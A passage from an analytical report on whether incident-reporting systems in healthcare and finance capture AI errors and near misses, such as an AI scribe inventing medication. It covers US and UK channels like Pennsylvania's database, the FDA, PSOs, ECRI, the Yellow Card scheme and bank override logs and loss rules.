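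Near misses are even easier to dismiss. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research from several countries, found that some nurses did not regard near misses as errors and some saw them as a routine part of the job. In *Medical Error Reporting among healthcare workers in a Kenyan tertiary level hospital*, only 22.1% of participants said they would consistently document an error caught before it reached the patient.

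Staff who don't file a report have often still told someone. Among the Kenyan staff who had encountered a medical error in the past two years, 86% had told someone informally, while 56% had used the official form. Only 24% of doctors had used the form, compared with 73% of nurses. A colleague who hears about an error can be more careful right away, but informal conversations leave no record that the hospital can search for patterns.

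People who correct AI drafts as part of their job may be even less likely to see a correction as worth reporting. The inspector general recommended that health agencies give hospitals a list of potentially reportable events, and a clinic could write a short list for its AI tools. That list should start with fabricated medication information in the AI scribe's drafts.

### Fear of blame

Many health workers expect unfair treatment after a mistake. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) collects hospitals' surveys of their own safety culture. AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores* summarises the 2024 results, from 284,036 staff at 445 hospitals. More than 80% said that hospital staff worked together as an effective team, but only 64% gave favourable answers about whether leaders treated people fairly and emphasised learning after a mistake.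 Hospitals choose whether to submit their results, and those with better cultures may well be more likely to do so. AHRQ cautions in its *SOPS Hospital Database* that the results do not represent all US hospitals.

The trade magazine 24x7 reports a similar figure from ECRI and The Just Culture Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject. They found that 60% of healthcare workers believed their organisation responded to error without punishing people. They also compared 12 industries and placed aviation among the most punitive, which counts against the view that pilots report because their employers are lenient. ASRS may have succeeded because it let pilots report to someone other than their employer or the regulator, which would fit the FAA's reason for bringing in NASA.

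In the Chinese survey by Li and colleagues, 63% of nurses agreed that fear of blame stopped them reporting, and 56% feared damage to their working relationships. Only 36% thought that errors received a fair, non-punitive response. The odds that a nurse had reported a near miss were about a third lower for each standard deviation increase in their score on a set of barriers, most of them kinds of fear.

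How well nurses thought the reporting system worked was more strongly associated with reporting. The odds of reporting roughly doubled for each standard deviation increase on a scale that covered whether nurses knew how to report, found it easy, received feedback and believed it prevented harm. Nurses' comfort with speaking up was not associated with reporting once Li and colleagues adjusted for the other factors. A nurse may be willing to challenge a surgeon about a missing sponge and still not fill in a form afterwards. But all the answers came from one questionnaire, and nurses may have learned how the system worked by reporting, rather than reporting because they already knew how it worked.

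Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a person who admits to overriding an AI tool has some reason to worry. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to read about cases in which a doctor received advice from an AI tool and the patient was later harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, people judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended departing from standard care, doctors who rejected the advice were not judged more favourably for doing so. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI tool had found it than if the tool had also missed it.

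These experiments concern lawsuits after serious harm, not near misses, and participants read a short description instead of sitting through a trial. They still suggest that doctors will report an AI error they corrected more readily than good advice they ignored, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

### Hidden use of AI

Some people cannot report an AI error without revealing that they used AI. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 57% of the employees among them said they had hidden their use of AI at work and presented its output as their own. The figure is self-reported, and the hidden use could be anything from tidying an email to writing a whole analysis, but it suggests that concealment is common.

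If an employer bans chatbots, an accountant who finds a made-up tax rule in a chatbot's answer can't warn colleagues about it without admitting to using a banned tool. Even where the employer allows AI, people may worry that admitting they used it will make them seem lazy or replaceable. If they do report the error, they can describe it as their own and leave out the chatbot.

Concealing the use of unapproved tools reduces the number of reports and skews which tools they cover. Suppose that 25,000 of the 100,000 outputs in the worked example come from unapproved tools, and nobody reports errors in those. If the other rates stay the same, reports fall from 80 to 60. The 20 missing reports all concern tools that the organisation has never tested and does not know its staff are using, so a manager who reads the remaining 60 might reasonably conclude that only the approved tool makes mistakes.

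A promise not to punish honest errors does little for people who use unapproved tools, because it does not cover their decision to use them. An employer that wants reports about these tools has to say in advance how it will treat the people who report.

### Lack of time

In the survey by Li and colleagues, 57% of nurses said lack of time stopped them from reporting, and only 36% found the process easy. For *Beyond the report*, Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 clinicians at a British maternity service. The clinicians complained of complicated forms, trouble logging in and no protected time for reporting, and said near misses often went unrecorded when the outcome was good.

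If a report takes five minutes, the 80 that doctors at the invented clinics send each year take under seven hours in total. Reporting all 1,600 catches would take 133 hours. Most of those reports would describe errors the clinics already knew about, so doctors would probably be right to spend the time on patients instead.

A clinic needs only enough reports to recognise each kind of fault, and some idea of whether the reporting rate is changing. A button that flagged an error in five seconds would cut the time to report all 1,600 catches to just over two hours, and the clinic could ask for details about only a few. But making reporting easy is not enough. The doctors in Dai and colleagues' study could comment inside the app, and most never did. Li and colleagues also found that time pressure had no clear association with reporting once they allowed for other factors, so some people who say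 they are too busy may mean that reporting is not worth the time.

### No feedback

People who hear nothing back after a report have good reason to doubt that reporting helps. Li and colleagues asked nurses whether they agreed with 20 statements about reporting and safety, and the statement about receiving feedback after a report had the lowest agreement, at 23%. Nurses who expected feedback were more likely to have reported, though some may have expected it only because they had received a reply to an earlier report.

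A midwife told Beecham and colleagues that she had filed many reports, often with recommendations, but "I don't ever recall getting any response back from that". Others had received stock answers, such as that the hospital was recruiting, which did not address the problem they had described. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* likewise found that a lack of feedback and learning discouraged staff, as did fear of the consequences.

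The problem may be worse than poor communication, because hospitals often have little to tell the people who report. Fierce Healthcare reports that investigators in the later inspector general's study had enough information about 48 of the harm events that hospitals had captured. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those events, and 11 of the investigations led to improvements. If hospitals treat near misses with no more urgency than actual harm, most people who report one will be right to suspect that their report changed nothing.

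AI tools add a further obstacle. A clinic can move a confusing label on a medicine shelf itself, but usually only the maker can fix an AI scribe that invents drugs. Unless the maker tells the clinic what it found, the clinic has no answer to give the doctor who reported the error. It can still warn the doctor's colleagues and tell the doctor that it has done so.

### Reports that leave out the AI

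People may report an error without knowing that an AI tool made it, like the pharmacist who queries the warfarin. A later search for AI problems will miss the report, so the formula needs another factor, the share of reports that identify the AI. If half of the 80 reports in the worked example do so, the clinics will count only 40 AI errors. The count could double the next year merely because the clinics began to label AI-drafted notes.

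Researchers have little evidence about how many near misses go unreported because nobody suspected an AI error. They can ask people why they did not report an event, but not about a cause those people never suspected. The ECRI survey of hospital quality and risk staff offers indirect evidence: more than a third were unsure whether an AI error had affected care. A pharmacist looking at a finished drug list is unlikely to detect such errors better than staff whose job is to investigate them.

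The pharmacist could identify the tool if the record carried a lasting mark showing which scribe had drafted the entry and when.

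## Do healthcare's incident systems record AI errors?

Incident systems in American and British healthcare receive some reports about AI tools, but apparently not many, and most of these systems have no reliable way to find them. Staff can usually describe an AI error in the free text of an ordinary form. If they don't mention AI, or don't know it was involved, nothing marks the report as AI-related among hundreds of thousands of others about problems such as falls and wrong doses. When ECRI opened a new reporting route for AI errors in August 2026, it said that no central system in healthcare tracked how often AI tools produce wrong or misleading output, or how often that output reaches a patient.

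The table compares the main channels. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, and the Yellow Card scheme collects reports of problems with medicines and devices in the UK.

| Channel | Who reports | What protects the reporter | How a report can show that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's state database | Hospitals, surgery centres, birthing centres and abortion facilities, which must report events with or without harm | State law keeps reports confidential and forbids retaliation | The reporter writes "AI" and the product's name in the description |
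| FDA device database | Device makers and hospitals must report certain events; clinicians and patients may | The FDA withholds the names of people who report voluntarily | Analysts match the product to the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices |
| Patient Safety Organizations (PSOs) | Healthcare providers that choose to work with one | A federal legal privilege | Depends on the PSO's own form |
| ECRI's Problem Reporting Network | Healthcare organisations and their staff | ECRI promises confidentiality | The network has a route for suspected AI errors |
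| LFPSE, England | Staff who provide NHS care | No legal privilege like a PSO's | Staff can record that software was involved; it is unclear whether AI has its own code |
| Yellow Card, UK | Clinicians and patients may report; device makers must report serious incidents | The regulator keeps the reporter's identity confidential | The form has a category for software and apps, with or without AI |

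### Pennsylvania finds AI catching more problems than it causes

Pennsylvania is unusual among US states in requiring reports of events that did no harm. Its database received more than 300,000 reports in 2024, about 96% of them in the less serious of its two classes. That class includes near misses, which the state defines as events that someone intercepts or corrects before they reach the patient. The deleted warfarin line would fit that definition, so this is probably the general system most likely to collect large numbers of AI near misses.

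The Patient Safety Authority, a state agency, searched its incident database for events involving AI and found very few reports that described AI as a cause or contributing factor (*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, 2025). In most of the limited sample, AI had prevented or detected a problem, often by spotting something on a scan that a person had missed. The reports came from large and small hospitals and from many kinds of ward.

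Some of the detections did little to help the patient. Several hospitals used AI to predict when a patient at risk of falling was about to get out of bed. In many of the reports, the alert worked but staff still could not reach the patient before the fall. Counting such a report as a success for AI would overstate how much the AI helped. The hospital needs to know how much warning the alert gave and how far away the nearest nurse was.

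In the few cases where AI contributed to the event, it had either misread an image or overwhelmed the staff. One hospital introduced a new AI program for a monitoring device, and the program produced so many more notifications that staff were reportedly late to identify an urgent finding. As with the pensioner's fraud alert, the program could have caused the delay even if its output was accurate.

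The Authority did not publish counts, so nobody can calculate the ratio of catches to errors. Even a large ratio would be hard to interpret, because AI is easier to see when it catches a mistake than when it makes one. If software marks a fracture that a radiologist missed, everyone involved knows where the mark came from, but if an AI scribe adds a false diagnosis, the next reader sees a note with a doctor's signature. The Authority's sample mostly involved bed monitoring, patient monitors, image reading and dictation, and in the first three, staff can usually tell which output came from a machine.

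It can also be unclear what counts as an event. In an interview with Patient Safety Beat, *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, Jones, who directs data science and research at the Authority, asks whether it is an event when a clinician disregards an AI recommendation that does not suit the patient, or when a recommendation is less than ideal but not exactly wrong. She suspects that many clinicians see such moments as an expected part of working with AI and so don't report them. Pennsylvania hospitals already have a legal duty to report, but it can only work if someone thinks of the correction as an event. Their experience therefore counts against the idea that a legal duty would get these near misses reported.

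The Authority now asks reporters to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description, name the product and give the full context. This takes little effort and should help identify incidents involving AI, but the number of reports that mention AI may then rise even if the tools haven't changed.

### The FDA's database covers devices, and often lacks detail

The FDA collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Such a malfunction is often a near miss, so makers of AI devices must already report some near misses. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries.

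Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated With FDA Medical Device Reports*, read 429 reports to the FDA about AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 (25.2%) were possibly related to the AI, while 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The rest had other causes, since AI-enabled devices can also have ordinary faults, such as a bad cable. Even if AI was at fault in every "possible" case, its share of the reports could be anywhere from 25% to 60%, depending on how many of the 148 unclear reports also involved AI errors.

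A newer analysis is no more encouraging. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the existing system was insufficient for assessing the safety and effectiveness of AI devices.

One problem is that device databases work best for things that visibly break. A nurse can see when an infusion pump stops, and an engineer can take it apart. But an image-reading model that starts missing more tumours shows no visible change. Each miss also looks like an isolated case, because anyone who reads scans misses some tumours. The manufacturer could find the pattern by comparing thousands of results with later diagnoses, but the person filling in a report has only one patient's scan.

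AI scribes mostly fall outside the database, which is the country's main record of device failures, because in 2016 Congress removed much administrative and record-keeping software from the legal definition of a medical device. Yet scribes were the AI tool that hospital safety staff in ECRI's survey encountered most often, at 37%, ahead of decision support built into the record system and AI chatbots for clinicians, both at 31%.

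### Patient Safety Organizations offer the strongest protection

A US hospital that wants to keep a candid report from lawyers can send it to a patient safety organization (PSO). A 2005 federal law makes the report and the PSO's analysis of it privileged, so a patient who sues generally cannot obtain them, and a licensing board generally cannot use them against the doctor. The law also forbids hospitals from punishing employees for reporting in good faith. In a criminal case, a judge can order disclosure, but only after deciding in private that the report contains evidence of a crime and that the information is not reasonably available elsewhere.

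This privilege is the closest thing in the table to the protection that Kirwan's pilot lacked when he explained why he had overridden an AI tool. If a doctor tells a PSO in a report that she signed an AI scribe's draft without reading it, the patient's lawyer will probably never see her report. But as with ASRS, the protection covers only the report, not the medical record or other information that exists apart from it. The scribe's log might show that she signed the draft four seconds after opening it, and a court could demand that log.

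Secrecy also makes it harder to learn how often PSOs receive reports about AI. Each PSO can add a question about AI to its form, but analysts can pool the answers nationally only if the forms match. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI would have helped by requiring the health department to work with PSOs on a common framework for capturing clinical errors caused by AI. It also required them to work on a design for a central record of incidents that caused harm, which would have left out near misses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

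In September 2025, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a private group of health systems and technology companies, issued joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance recommends that hospitals voluntarily send blinded reports of AI safety events to an independent body, such as a patient safety organization (PSO). Blinding, like de-identification, hides who was involved. Hospitals don't have to follow the guidance to be accredited.

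If a hospital removes the doctor's name from a report before sending it, the recipient can't call the doctor with questions, as ASRS analysts do before they remove a name. Hospitals also need to include the product's name, the date, and the version if they can find it. Omitting these details to avoid embarrassing the maker would protect the wrong party and make the report of little use to other hospitals.

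### ECRI's route for AI errors

ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has taken reports about medical devices and technology since 1972. In August 2026, ECRI added a route for reporting suspected AI errors, incorrect outputs and unsafe behaviour. It is free and accepts errors that were caught as well as those that reached a patient. It covers AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices, so a doctor could report an AI scribe without working out whether the law counts it as a device.

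ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the person who sent it what they found. Few schemes promise this, and nurses and midwives in the surveys and interviews on reporting named the lack of a reply as one of their main complaints. If the experts find a hazard, they publish a warning with recommendations and inform the maker, hospitals and regulators. ECRI cannot order a maker to repair its product, but its warnings will influence buyers because it tests devices independently.

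ECRI promises confidentiality, but its announcement doesn't mention a legal privilege for reports to the network. ECRI also runs a PSO, which has gathered more than eight million reports, and it encourages hospitals to use PSOs and any required state or federal channels as well. A hospital that fears a lawsuit would be wise to ask which channel to use before it writes anything down, though this advice will not increase the number of reports.

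The accompanying survey is better evidence of what hospitals know about AI errors than of how often AI makes them. Besides the 31% of respondents who had encountered a wrong or misleading AI output in the past year, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. The unsure group didn't know whether they had encountered a wrong output at all, which is a more basic uncertainty than whether one had affected a patient.

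Of the 124 respondents, about 38 had encountered a wrong AI output, and about 11 (9%) knew of an error that had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. If the 11 are among the 38, about 27 people knew only of errors that somebody stopped or that made no difference. The sample is small, and ECRI was arguing for its own reporting network. But if about 27 safety staff each knew of at least one such error, AI near misses are probably not very rare.

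### In the UK, the right form depends on the tool's legal status

A doctor in England can record the deleted warfarin line in LFPSE, which is not restricted to regulated devices, but few family doctors use it. Staff can indicate that an IT system or software was involved in an incident, but it is unclear whether they can mark the software as AI. NHS England's quarterly figures divide events by type and by harm and give no count for AI. A general code for software would group invented drugs in an AI scribe's notes with a frozen screen. Analysts would have to search the descriptions to separate the two, as they do in Pennsylvania.

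The Yellow Card scheme, run by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), accepts reports of near misses and covers AI products that are medical devices. Many clinicians may not know this. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) reports that some respondents were unaware that the scheme applied to devices at all. One health professional called for a central system that "mirrors" the Yellow Card, to collect errors, hallucinations and misdiagnoses.

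What that professional asked for partly exists. If an AI tool for reading X-rays misses a fracture, the Yellow Card scheme is already the place to report it. The same is not true of many AI scribes. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes recent MHRA guidance on *ambient voice technology*, the British name for AI scribes. Under that guidance, ambient voice products are medical devices unless they are intended only to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review.

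Two AI scribes could therefore make the same error, such as inventing a drug, and only one of the errors would clearly belong in the Yellow Card scheme. The difference depends on each product's intended purpose, as set by its maker, which a busy doctor is unlikely to know. The doctor could report the error anyway, but the regulator has less power over a product it does not regulate.

The exemption also assumes that a clinician reviews the scribe's output. That assumption is weakest when automation bias has set in, which is when the clinic most needs someone outside to spot errors. The MHRA does advise users of these products to consider how to deploy them safely, but this leaves the clinic to monitor a tool that it did not build and that the maker may change without notice.

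### What the National Commission recommended

The call for evidence was part of the work of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that the MHRA set up in September 2025 to advise it. The call drew 761 responses, about two-thirds of them from individuals. In each main group, including industry, between 61% and 68% thought the current rules for monitoring AI products already in use were insufficient. Health professionals said that safety incidents in general go unreported, partly because of workload. Respondents asked for a national system for AI incidents and for guidance on what to report and what to leave out.

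People who answer a government consultation about AI are likely to have strong opinions about it, so the percentages do not represent all clinicians. The complaint that staff don't know about the Yellow Card is more useful, because the MHRA could easily raise awareness, for example with posters.

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. They include improving the Yellow Card scheme, sharing more information about incidents, and having makers report more regularly on how their AI devices perform, including when performance gets worse. Regular reports would help with failures that no single user can see, such as an image-reading model that slowly misses more tumours. But the reports would come from makers, who have less reason than clinics to look for problems. The Commission also wants stronger enforcement powers, including fines, which might partly make up for this.

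The Commission also recommends that the public be able to look up safety information about a particular AI device, including any adverse incidents, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). This would be valuable to hospitals choosing between products and to the doctors who have to use them. But the incident counts would need careful labelling, since they also depend on how widely people use a product and how readily they report. If buyers simply avoid the product with the most reported incidents, makers will have a reason to discourage reports.

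In February 2026 the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK bodies that regulate health professionals, argued that Yellow Card data on AI devices should distinguish, where possible, between faults in the product and problems in how people used it, such as inadequate training or a misunderstood output. Regulators need to know this because the remedies differ, but many AI near misses involve both. For example, a tool might suggest too high a dose of gentamicin, and a tired doctor might accept it without checking the patient's kidney function.

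The distinction could also discourage reporting. The Professional Standards Authority wants it partly to guide proportionate action by professional regulators, who can stop someone from practising. A doctor who suspects that a report might be coded as "inappropriate use" has a good reason not to send it. It would be safer if an analyst made that judgement after talking to the reporter, and if the scheme withheld reporters' names from professional regulators, as NASA withholds pilots' names from the FAA.

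The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA is to issue draft guidance by the end of December 2026 on how makers should manage changes to AI devices, consult in 2027 on which products count as devices and how to classify them, and publish a full plan by spring 2027. For reporting, the consultation may matter most, because it could decide whether an AI scribe's errors belong in the Yellow Card scheme. The guidance on changes could also help if makers had to tell users about each new version, because an analyst with two similar reports could then work out whether they concerned the same model.

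In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced that it had recently begun investigating ambient voice technology (scribes) in hospitals. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said the technology was spreading although its implications for patient safety were not fully understood.

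An investigation has two advantages over a reporting form. HSSIB can watch doctors use a scribe in a hospital, so it can find errors that nobody noticed or thought worth reporting. The law also restricts the disclosure of what people tell its investigators, so a doctor who admits to skimming drafts has more protection than an LFPSE entry would give. But the investigation covers hospitals, so it does not include the doctor with the knee patient, who works in a general practice.

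### Few events, or few reports?

The low counts could mean that AI tools rarely make errors, that people don't recognise the errors, that they recognise them but don't report them, or that they report them in a form that nobody can find afterwards.

For near misses with AI scribes, the first explanation is very hard to defend. Researchers who examined the scribes' notes directly found many errors, including some that doctors considered dangerous. At the rate found in the Davis pilot, its 31 physicians would receive about 2,400 drafts a year with a potentially serious error. That would equal 0.8% of the reports Pennsylvania received about all kinds of events in 2024. Many scribes are used in doctors' offices, which do not report to the state's database, and one pilot is weak evidence for an annual rate. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, a handful of small clinics would produce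 hundreds of these near misses a year.

It is more plausible that AI has so far done little serious *harm*. Doctors catch many of the dangerous errors, and many of the rest concern details that never affect treatment, as in the trial of AI-drafted discharge documents. Pennsylvania's reports suggest that image-reading tools may well prevent more harm than they cause. But the low counts add little support for this, because US hospitals' own systems missed about half of the patient harm that federal investigators found, and most of that harm was presumably easier to recognise than a wrong line in a record.

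The best evidence that errors go unrecognised is that 35% of ECRI's respondents could not say whether they had encountered a wrong output. These were mostly people whose job is to know about such errors. The discharge trial, in which staff missed most of the wrong abbreviations, supports the same explanation.

A non-AI case in the Patient Safety Authority's newsletter shows how a hospital-wide fault can produce only one report. A nurse noticed that her pager was not receiving alarms from a patient's heart monitor. She sent test pages to her colleagues and found that their pagers weren't working either. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had reported it, because a pager that has stopped working looks the same as one with no alarms to deliver. An AI tool that stops flagging sepsis would likewise look like one with no cases to flag, and anyone counting reports would think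 that only one unit had a problem.

Some evidence also suggests that people stay silent about errors they have seen, though this is harder to separate from failing to notice them. The doctors in Dai and colleagues' study commented on only about 466 encounters. If their scribe had made potentially serious errors at the rate found at Davis, about 2,650 of the drafts would have contained one. Even if every comment had described such an error, which is unlikely, more than 80% of those drafts would have received no comment. The two hospital systems may have used different products, and the doctors will have overlooked some errors, so this cannot show how many they noticed and did not mention. Jones suspects that clinicians regard bad recommendations as part of the job, and some British professionals did not know that the Yellow Card scheme applied. Both are further reasons to think that people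 leave errors they have seen unreported, but neither measures how often it happens.

Unlabelled reports are the easiest of these problems to demonstrate, because Handley and colleagues had the reports and still could not classify a third of them. Better searching would find some unlabelled reports. Asked about her team's own use of AI, Jones told Patient Safety Beat that large language models could find reports that describe an idea without using the expected keyword. Such a search might find a nurse's complaint that "the dictation thing put in a drug he isn't on", but it would miss the pharmacist's report about the warfarin, because nothing in that report points to a scribe.

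## Do financial firms' incident systems record AI errors?

Banks and brokers record AI errors that lose money, draw complaints or interrupt a service, but they seldom have a reason to record errors that an employee corrects in time. The main exception is the override log, in which some banks note each case where a person rejected or changed a model's output. An override log can capture near misses without anyone deciding to file a report, and the need for that decision is one of the main obstacles to reporting in healthcare. But in April 2026, US regulators withdrew the guidance that asked banks to analyse their overrides.

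### What triggers a record

An *operational loss* is money that a firm loses because its people, processes or systems failed, or because of an outside event such as fraud. The Basel framework, the international standard for how much capital banks must hold, requires larger banks to keep ten years of data on these losses. They may leave out losses below €20,000, and national regulators can raise that threshold. Near misses cost nothing, so the required data doesn't include them. The Basel Committee, which writes the framework, says banks typically collect data on near misses too, but each bank decides how thoroughly.

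Basel sorts losses into seven types, none specific to AI. Its detailed examples put "model errors" under flawed products and "model/system misoperation" under mistakes in handling transactions, so two banks could classify the same AI fault differently. If an AI filter lets a fraudulent payment through, the bank will probably record the loss as external fraud, so an analyst who later searches the data for AI failures will miss it.

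Complaint records depend on what customers report. UK firms record complaints and send totals to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and US brokers send quarterly statistics on written complaints to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. A client who complains about a false statement in a letter probably won't know that AI drafted the letter.

Firms must also report serious incidents to their supervisors. In the UK, the FCA's *Reporting operational incidents* describes the duties that apply until March 2027, and its *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) sets out the rules that will replace them. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* gives the new deadlines. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. US banks have 36 hours to report. Pape's *Regulators answered half of banks'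 data-security asks* (2026) contrasts this deadline with the regulators' unenforceable promise to tell banks within 72 hours when the regulators suffer a breach.

| Rules | What a firm must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU (DORA) | A major technology incident | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it |
| UK, until 17 March 2027 | Anything of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice; payment firms also report major incidents | Depends on the rule |
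| UK, from 18 March 2027 | An incident that the firm reasonably believes poses a risk of intolerable harm to consumers, or a risk to the soundness of firms or to the market | 24 hours after the firm judges that the incident meets a threshold; 4 hours from detection for payment firms |
| US banks | A serious computer-security incident | 36 hours |

None of these duties is aimed at near misses. When the FCA consulted on its new rules, some firms asked it to exclude near misses explicitly, and the final policy says "Firms do not have to report near-misses". Firms should still consider whether to mention one through existing channels, such as a call to their supervisor. *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting*, a law firm's note, counts an incident as a near miss if the firm thwarted it or contained it before it reached a threshold. Under that definition, a short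 outage that inconvenienced thousands of people could be a near miss.

The exclusion suits the purpose of these reports, which is to help the FCA decide quickly which incidents need a response. Many reports of corrected typing errors would slow that down. The FCA has also cut the form to ten required questions for about 90% of the firms it regulates. ABCUL, the trade body for British credit unions, gives its members a list of fields that includes a description of the incident, its severity and when the firm detected it. A firm can presumably mention AI in the description, but analysts would then have to search free text to find it, as they do in Pennsylvania.

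### The rise and fall of the override rule

An underwriter who refuses a loan that a model recommends has overridden the model. In 2011, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued guidance asking banks to document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how they turned out (OCC, 2011). The agencies treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model probably needed revision.

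Tracking loans made against a model's recommendation can show whether the model or the underwriters were right. Suppose a model recommends refusing 50 small businesses because it puts their average chance of default at 20%, but underwriters lend to them anyway. If the model's estimate is correct, about ten will default. If only three do, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the bank should read the underwriters' reasons to find out what the model leaves out.

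Banks learn less from overrides in which an underwriter refuses an applicant whom the model would have accepted, because they usually never find out whether the applicant would have repaid. The override log also mixes the model's errors with the underwriters' own, and it omits every bad recommendation that an underwriter accepted. Because the log is automatic, the count doesn't depend on how often underwriters report the errors they catch, but it still depends on how often they catch them. A fall in overrides may therefore mean only that underwriters have stopped checking.

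On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds the old text, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds the Fed's version, SR 11-7. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention overrides. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It covers conventional AI, such as a model that scores loan applications, but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. Banks have to work out suitable controls for those themselves.

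The loss may be smaller than it looks. Banks can still keep override logs, and the new guidance still encourages them to compare a model's output with actual outcomes and to listen to its users. Basel's capital rules also require banks that set their capital with their own rating models to identify overrides and track them separately. But a medium-sized bank that never had such a model and kept a log only because its examiners asked for one now has less reason to continue.

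In November 2026, the OCC addressed some of what the guidance left out by giving its examiners a framework for assessing banks' generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence" in line with a presidential order (OCC, 2026). The framework's sixteen components include performance monitoring and reporting. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so an AI tool's contribution to a bad loan belongs under credit risk and its contribution to a failed payment under operational risk. This is reasonable for managing risk, since the loss is the same whatever caused it, but a bank could follow the framework closely and still not know how many AI errors it had last year. The framework also sets no supervisory expectations for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

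### Three invented events

A bakery applies for a €40,000 loan. The bank's AI model recommends approval because it has counted a one-off insurance payout as regular income. The underwriter reads the accounts, spots the payout and refuses the loan.

The bank has lost nothing, so it has no operational loss to record. If it keeps an override log, the refusal should appear there. But the underwriter might instead correct the income figure and rerun the model, which then recommends refusal. A log that compares only the final recommendation with the final decision will show nothing. The Basel rules address this by requiring banks to monitor cases where someone altered a model's inputs. A US lender must also keep the information it used to assess an application, for 12 months if the applicant is a small business. The wrong recommendation may therefore survive in the loan file, but a search for incidents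 won't find it there.

If the underwriter misses the error and the bakery defaults, the AI tool's mistake could cost the bank €40,000 and still not appear in its incident data. The Basel rules exclude losses from the operational data if a bank's capital for credit risk already covers them, because otherwise the bank would count them twice. The bank would therefore normally record the loss as a bad loan rather than an operational loss.

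In the second event, an adviser at a brokerage asks a generative AI tool to draft a letter to a client. The draft says the client can withdraw from an investment at any time without charge, but withdrawals in the first two years carry a 3% charge. The adviser corrects the sentence and sends the letter.

This event creates no incident record. The client has nothing to complain about, and an override log for credit models does not cover a drafting tool. US brokers must keep copies of the letters they send, but the letter sent in this case is correct. The false sentence might survive in the tool's own log, since FINRA's oversight report for 2026 suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used. But nothing in the log would mark the sentence as false. To find the error, the firm would have to compare drafts with the letters it sent, then ask the adviser why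 she had changed this one.

In the third event, a bank updates its AI fraud filter at nine in the morning. For the next hour the filter blocks legitimate card payments by 30,000 people, 4% of the bank's customers, until engineers restore the old version. The bank receives 600 complaints and pays €15,000 in compensation.

The bank's engineers will have logged the fault, and its complaints team will have 600 records of it. The compensation is below Basel's €20,000 threshold, so the bank can leave it out of the loss data, though many banks set a lower threshold. In the EU, the bank must keep an internal record if the fault meets DORA's definition of a technology incident. Unless there was a malicious intrusion, the bank must report the incident only if it affected a critical service and exceeded the thresholds for at least two measures of seriousness. These thresholds include 100,000 customers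 or 10% of the service's users, two hours of downtime, and €100,000 in costs, and the fault is far below all three.

Under the UK's new rules, the fault is an operational incident because it disrupted a service to customers. It probably isn't reportable, since the consumer threshold requires a risk of "intolerable" harm from which people cannot easily recover. The FCA declined to set numerical thresholds, leaving the judgement to the firm. In the US, reporting depends largely on whether 4% is a material portion of the bank's customers. At a bank ten times the size, the same hour-long fault could block 300,000 people, cost €150,000 and be a major incident in the EU.

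| Record | Loan recommendation | Client letter | Fraud filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational loss data | No | No | Only if the bank uses a threshold of €15,000 or less |
| Override log | Yes, if the bank keeps one and it captures changed inputs | No | No, unless staff release payments by hand |
| Model risk review | Perhaps, if similar overrides accumulate | Unlikely | Probably |
| Complaints | Only if the bakery complains | No | Yes |
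| Report to a supervisor | No | No | Probably not |

Of the three cases, only the fraud filter inconvenienced customers, and only the fraud filter is sure to leave a record marked as a problem. The letter is most like the deleted warfarin line in a doctor's note. Even a finance firm with a loss database, a complaints team and a model risk department would learn no more from the letter than a small clinic would.

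### What supervisors know about AI incidents

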